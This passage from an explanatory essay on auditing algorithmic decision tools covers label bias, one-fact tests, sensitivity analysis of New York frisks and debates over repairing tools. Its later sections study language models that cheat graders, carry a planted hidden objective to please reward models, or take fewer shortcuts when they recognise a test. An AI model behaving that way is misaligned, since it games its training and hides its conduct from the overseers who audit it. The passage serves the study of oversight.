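where P₀ is a safe starting behaviour and λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is close to zero, the system stays near P₀, and when λ is large, the proxy dominates. Goldilocks' law states that some value of λ, paired with a suitable proxy, beats P₀ on average, but it does not tell a designer how to find either one. The recommender example is forgiving, since stopping at any proxy value between 4 and 14 leaves utility above its starting level. In a real system nobody can see the utility column, and stopping early also gives up some of the benefits that made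 the system worth building.

A fourth approach is to explain the goals instead of only listing them. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It replaced an earlier list of separate principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This approach resembles how the box carrier completes her contract, because someone who understands the reason for a rule can apply it to a case the rule does not mention. When aims conflict, the model should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. This priority also supports regular revision, since a model that accepts oversight should let people correct its objective.

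A model still has to learn the explanations through training, and a reward-seeking model could learn to give answers that fit them without adopting the reasons behind them. Gray Swan's results cannot show whether the approach works, because Anthropic's newest models cheated rarely but so did OpenAI's, and the companies' training methods differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on the rules alone and one on the rules with their reasons, and then give both tasks that the rules do not cover.

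## How audits find what is missing

The Dutch probation service used swapped formulas for seven years before an outside inspectorate compared its software with the published method. That comparison was part of an audit, a systematic examination of a tool, ideally by people who did not build it and who gain nothing if it passes. Auditors use several methods, each of which can find some omissions but not others.

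The most common check measures accuracy on the tool's own label, and it misses most omissions. The loan tool that left out savings was perfectly calibrated. The hospital score predicted spending equally well for Black and white patients, and the pneumonia models' mistake about asthma matched the held-back records. A liver score could predict five-year survival perfectly and still ignore the sixth year. Testing on held-back cases also cannot show what happens when conditions change. Low accuracy may suggest that a useful input is missing, but it does not show which one, or whether anyone could have recorded it.

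### Comparing scores with another outcome

To find label bias, an auditor can compare the scores with an outcome the tool was not built to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness. Coston and colleagues describe a similar check on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps hotline staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Its score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Since officials make that decision, the score could reflect their habits instead of the danger to the child. Researchers therefore looked at hospital records and found that children with higher scores were also at higher risk of needing emergency or hospital treatment for an injury.

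This is better evidence than another test on removals, because doctors, not child-welfare staff, recorded the injuries. But Coston and colleagues warn that a second measure may share the faults of the first. If poor families both attract more attention from officials and rely more on emergency departments, the two records could agree for reasons unrelated to abuse. Hospital records also miss neglect that causes no injury.

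The same method can find an omitted payoff only if somebody has measured the missing goal. It does not help with selective labels, because there is no record of what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Reading the model

An auditor can check a short model weight by weight against what experts know, which is how the pneumonia team found the asthma rule. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) used 165,000 non-violent cases from a large US city to build a bail rule short enough to apply in one's head. A defendant gets points for age and for previous missed court dates, and is released without bail if the total is below 10.5.

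| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 and over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

Anyone can see from this table that a 19-year-old who has missed court once (14 points) must post bail, while a 35-year-old who has missed it twice (10 points) is released without bail. A court that believes in leniency for the young can object before using the rule. The researchers estimated that the rule would require bail from half as many defendants as judges did, while missed court dates would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A machine-learning model with 64 features did about equally well, so the readable format sacrificed almost no accuracy here.

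By reading a model, an auditor can find weights with the wrong sign, features that probably stand in for race, and value judgments like the one about age. Reading is less useful for finding facts the model lacks, because a distorted weight can look sensible. In the loan example, an auditor could not tell from the income coefficient of −3 that the true effect was −2. An auditor also can't detect a bad label from the weights, and needs to know what the builders trained the tool to predict. This information is useful even when the model is too complicated to read.

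### Changing one fact

Another method is to run a test case twice, changing one detail. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a test that journalists ran on Retorio, a tool that scores job applicants' video interviews. When they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face, the score rose sharply. A bookshelf has no plausible effect on how well someone works, so the test exposed a fault without any data on job performance. The same method showed that the British liver score treated cancer as if it lengthened life.

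These tests take little effort to run and are good at finding coding errors and inputs that the tool misuses, but their results are easy to over-interpret. A changed score may be correct, since a recidivism tool should usually give a woman a lower risk than a man with the same record. An unchanged score does not prove that a tool is fair. The lender that deleted the group column and scored people by neighbourhood would pass, because switching an applicant from group B to group A would change nothing, yet it would still refuse 80% of group B. An auditor could change the neighbourhood too, but would then have to decide which facts belong to the trait and which are separate. Auditors also cannot vary a fact that the tool does not take in, such as the savings missing from the loan form.

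### Testing elsewhere, and before people act

Testing a tool in a new place can reveal distribution shift. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used US pretrial tool, was built on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that some places using the tool have a violent reoffending rate less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The tool's risk thresholds are therefore badly wrong there and lead to too many detentions. A local calibration test would have shown this.

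The timing of a prediction matters when staff may already have acted on the problem. Researchers found that Epic's first sepsis model did no better than chance once they excluded predictions made after treatment had begun. This kind of test requires a record of the time of each order and score, as well as the final outcome.

Testing a tool in new places will not reveal a fault that is the same everywhere. If Black patients receive less care than equally ill white patients across the country, a score trained on spending will predict spending well in each new hospital. A tool can also predict accurately everywhere and do no good. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout had weak or no effect on students' success. By contrast, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation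 rate by 7 percentage points. Both systems may forecast well, so only a comparison of students with and without each system can show whether it helps.

### How strong would an unseen factor have to be?

Each of these methods relies on recorded facts. Sensitivity analysis addresses unrecorded factors by calculating how strong one would have to be to overturn a finding.

Suppose an audit finds that a lender refuses applicants from group B 6 percentage points more often than applicants from group A with the same recorded facts. The lender replies that its loan officers also ask about savings, which are not in the records. By the omitted-variable bias formula, savings would explain the whole gap if γδ = 6, where γ is the effect of having savings on the chance of refusal, in percentage points, and δ is the share of applicants with savings in group B minus the share in group A. If having savings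 lowers the chance of refusal by 20 points (γ = −20), the share with savings would have to be 30 points lower in group B (δ = −0.3). The auditor doesn't know the real difference, but can judge whether 30 points is plausible and could estimate it by surveying a few hundred applicants.

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) used a more elaborate version on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk people they had stopped (pat down their outer clothing) if they suspected a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. These were human decisions, but an auditor could test a tool's recommendations in the same way.

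The standard method compares people who are alike on every recorded fact, which can hide unjustified disparities. In an invented example, officers stop 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians, and 2% of each group carry a weapon. The officers tick a box for "furtive movements" for 60 of the Black pedestrians and 20 of the white ones. They frisk 80% of the people with a tick and 30% of the others, so they frisk 60 Black and 40 white pedestrians. An auditor who compares people with a tick only to each other, and does the same for people without one, finds no racial gap. But the box is unrelated to carrying a weapon, so it doesn't justify frisking Black pedestrians more often. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this included-variable bias. It is the reverse of omitted-variable bias because the auditor has controlled for too much.

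To deal with both biases, Jung and colleagues first used the 2008 and 2009 stops that led to a frisk to model a person's chance of carrying a weapon from all the recorded facts, including race. They then applied the model to everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, and compared how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated risk. In this comparison, a recorded fact such as furtive movements counts only as far as it predicts a weapon. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians.

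| People compared | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stopped | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| People alike on all recorded facts | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| People with the same estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| People with the same risk, in the same kind of place | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The gap at equal risk is larger than the raw gap because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped. A city that relied on the second row would have concluded that most of the disparity had an innocent explanation.

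The third step is to consider what officers might have noticed but not written down. An evasive answer, for example, could make an officer more likely to frisk someone and also be a real sign of a weapon. Risk estimates based only on people whom officers frisked would then be too high for the people they let go, which is the selective labels problem again.

Suppose 800 people have the same race and the same recorded facts, and half of them answer evasively. An evasive answer triples the odds of a frisk, from 1:1 to 3:1, and triples the odds of a weapon, from 1:9 to 3:9. (Real weapon rates are far lower, but these are easier to follow.)

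| Answer | People | Frisked | Chance of a weapon | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 400 | 300 | 25% | 75 |
| Ordinary | 400 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

The auditor sees that officers found 95 weapons in 500 frisks and assigns a 19% risk to all 800 people. The true average is 17.5%, and the risk is 15% among the 300 people whom officers did not frisk. A fairly strong hidden factor therefore makes the auditor's estimate of average risk only 1.5 points too high, because most of the factor's effect already shows up in the weapons found.

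Jung and colleagues ran this calculation in reverse on the real stops. They assumed a hidden factor that could be present in any share of each racial group and could multiply the odds of a frisk, and of a weapon, by up to three. For each combination of these values, they corrected the risks and compared the groups again. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of being frisked than white pedestrians of equal risk, even under the least favourable assumptions.

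The limit of three needs a justification, since a large enough omitted factor could explain any disparity. The researchers built an artificial set of stops in which they knew the true disparity, then deleted 20 yes-or-no facts about the circumstances of each stop, including most of the official reasons for it. The range of estimates with a limit of three easily included the true disparity. Anyone disputing the New York finding therefore has to suggest an omitted factor that is stronger than the limit allows, common, and unevenly spread between groups.

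The finding concerns unequal effects and does not prove that officers meant to discriminate. In the artificial data, frisks did not depend directly on race, yet Black pedestrians had 1.6 times the odds of a frisk at equal risk. The test also assumes that the only legitimate purpose of a frisk is to find a weapon. If frisks in some areas also deter crime, the comparison leaves out a goal, which is why the researchers added the last row of the results. They warn that adding such controls can bring back included-variable bias. Sensitivity analysis would not have exposed a bad label, and it worked well here partly because finding a weapon is very close to what the officers wanted to know.

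### What access an auditor needs

An outsider who can only submit cases and see the scores can do little more than change one fact at a time. To read the model, an auditor needs its formula or code. Checking the scores against another outcome requires records of individuals, ideally linked to those of a different institution. To examine groups separately, an auditor needs to know who belongs to them, and testing whether overrides help requires a log of recommendations and decisions. Few auditors get as much access as the researchers in the hospital study had.

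Suppliers have reasons to offer less thorough audits. Narayanan points out that companies selling automated hiring tools often advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, which compare results between groups. As far as he knows, none of these companies has let independent auditors test whether its tool predicts job performance. He has called some of the products "elaborate random number generators", and a tool that scored applicants at random would pass a large enough bias audit because it would treat every group alike. Passing an audit may therefore show little about a tool unless the auditor chose what to test.

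Ludwig and Mullainathan see the same weakness in criminal justice. The agencies that buy risk tools often cannot judge their quality, and US law does not require the tools to pass trials like those for new drugs. The two economists add that US discrimination law, which lawmakers wrote with human decisions in mind, does not give outsiders the access to data and algorithms they need to check for bias.

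### Repair the tool or refuse it

Researchers disagree about what an institution should do when its tool fails an audit. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan take the strictest position. They use the term predictive optimization for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then examined eight influential ones, including COMPAS and the hospital spending score.

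Wang and colleagues describe seven recurring flaws. Several appeared in the earlier cases, including labels that do not match the goal and distribution shift. Another is that people may change their behaviour to improve their score. A proposed US system for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients by how many years they would live after a transplant. This would have given people with failing kidneys less reason to look after them, because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. Wang and colleagues also object that many systems give people no real way to contest a decision. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused about 30,000 parents.

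Wang and colleagues conclude that any predictive optimization system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify how it avoids the flaws they identify. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it falls short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. A proper appeals process, for instance, needs staff, which uses up some of the savings that made the system attractive.

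Coston and colleagues want builders to ask, before anyone discusses fairness, whether the decision can be turned into a prediction problem using data that contain both a sound measure of what people want to know and features that help predict it. If it can't, they would stop the project, because making the tool fair later may be impossible, or trying to may backfire. A court that cares about crime but has data only on arrests would have to answer this question before commissioning a score.

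Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that most faults come from careless construction and can often be repaired. New York City's old pretrial tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The replacement they helped build recommended release for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants, and its scores were calibrated by race. The city had set the new thresholds so that more people could be released without an expected rise in missed court dates.

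Some argue that people may do worse than algorithms and are harder to correct. In one study from the 1970s, judges in New Jersey predicted how likely 960 defendants were to reoffend, and their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what happened over the next 20 years. Researchers have exposed racial bias in how employers read CVs, but found little change two decades later. By contrast, a faulty algorithm can be examined and adjusted directly.

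The New York example supports part of this. Builders removed a racial gap from the tool's recommendations, but a gap of 3 percentage points in favour of white defendants returned when judges used the new tool. Whether a repair works also depends on what is wrong. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and none of the arrests of white residents are. A tool that takes race as a feature can learn to give less weight to a minority defendant's past arrests. This works if the tool is trained to predict missed court dates. But if it is trained to predict new arrests, false arrests also inflate the outcome it is trained on, and adding race will not remove them.

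An organisation that rejects a tool still has to make the decision some other way. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, such as ranking people by fixed categories or leaving the decision to staff. Without a bail tool, judges decide, and in the study by Angelova and colleagues most judges did worse than the tool. This is a serious objection to banning bail scores outright, but it is weaker when the comparison uses a doubtful label, because a judge who disagrees with a tool trained on arrests may be right about crime.

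The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both would accept some tools and reject others. They differ mainly on who must prove whether a tool is sound, and I think Wang and colleagues have the better argument. Outsiders usually lack the data to show that a tool is faulty, while the developer already has most of what an audit needs. Requiring the developer to justify the tool gives it a reason to share that data. A company could justify the hospital score by changing the label and showing the results. A company that sells arrest predictions as crime predictions would find this much harder, because nobody has a good measure of crime to test them against.

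### Audits of language models

A language model takes in free text and can do thousands of tasks, so an auditor cannot read its weights like a table of points. But changing one fact in the input is easier than with most decision tools, because the auditor only has to edit a sentence.

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with changes to details such as the patient's race, income or housing, but kept the medical facts the same. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income. For some groups of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender patients, they suggested a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) used the same method with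 real mortgage applications in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. Models recommended refusal more often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to use no bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

Both studies tested the models' advice in experiments, so they did not identify any actual patient or borrower whom a model had harmed. The companies have since replaced those models. The method has the same limits as before, since a model may infer race from a name or postcode even after someone deletes the explicit label. An instruction to avoid bias worked easily, which is a little worrying because a model might respond the same way to any sign that somebody is checking for bias.

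Auditors of language models also look for hidden objectives, which decision tools do not have. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to please the automated graders used in its training by exploiting their known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it using the model's internal workings, training data and behaviour in conversation, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

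This is good evidence that access matters, although four teams is a small sample. It is less clear how well the successful methods would work on an objective that nobody planted. The researchers had taught the model about the graders' errors through documents in its training data, which a team could search for. An objective that arose by itself might leave no such documents. The test of reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues does not need them. It applies the method of changing one fact to a belief, by varying what a model believes its grader wants and looking for changes in behaviour.

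### What METR could see at Anthropic

A recent assessment of Anthropic shows what deeper access can add. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time evaluators inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

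METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It calculated 1.9 from one index of test scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of those scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Publishing that range is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, because readers can see how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices.

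The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and a higher figure considered plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In May, a review by METR (2026) had found that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. An outsider with only the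 public documents could not have made all of these checks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public cannot repeat the audit. Anthropic said this material could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern, but readers must therefore trust METR's judgment. Even access to the evidence did not settle everything, because much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. The main estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, could be faster or slower.

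Independence is also an issue when a company chooses its own examiners. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that its examiners should not hold its shares. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' goodwill for access to their models.

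### When a model can recognise a test

Unlike a bail score, a language model may give different results when it is being audited, which undermines methods that rely on watching its behaviour. A single line mentioning a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 take far fewer shortcuts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on published alignment tests. She thinks it is too early to say that auditors "verify" safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

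An auditor cannot see whether a model recognises a test, but can work out how much recognition would have to matter. Suppose a model cheats in 4% of tests and, in the worst case, never cheats when it recognises one. If it recognises 80% of the tests, all the cheating comes from the other 20%, where its rate is 4%/0.2 = 20%. That is also the rate to expect in real use. A developer who could tolerate a rate of 10% would need good, separate evidence that the model recognises fewer than 60% of the tests, because this calculation does not give the true share.

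Other methods are less affected. Comparing results with an outside outcome still works well if the auditor checks what an agent did to the files and not just whether the grader passed its work. Reviewing records of real use is equivalent to testing at a new site, and a model is unlikely to mistake real use for a test, though privacy limits who can read the records. Inspecting a model's internal workings could reveal that it has recognised a test, but researchers can so far interpret only part of what they find. A careful audit of a language model therefore needs more access than an audit of a credit score, but the developer also has more secrets to protect.

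### Legal duties to audit

Few laws require audits as thorough as these. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year. The auditor must compare the tool's selection rates across sex, race and ethnicity, but need not test whether it picks good workers. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them fail. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part, but does not require them to use outside evaluators.

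Other duties come from agreements. Earnest must test its lending models every year because it signed a settlement with Massachusetts. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. US lenders have faced less pressure to test since July 2026, when the new federal rule stopped recognising disparate impact. A lender that never checks its scores for racial gaps now runs less legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, at least until the courts rule on the change.
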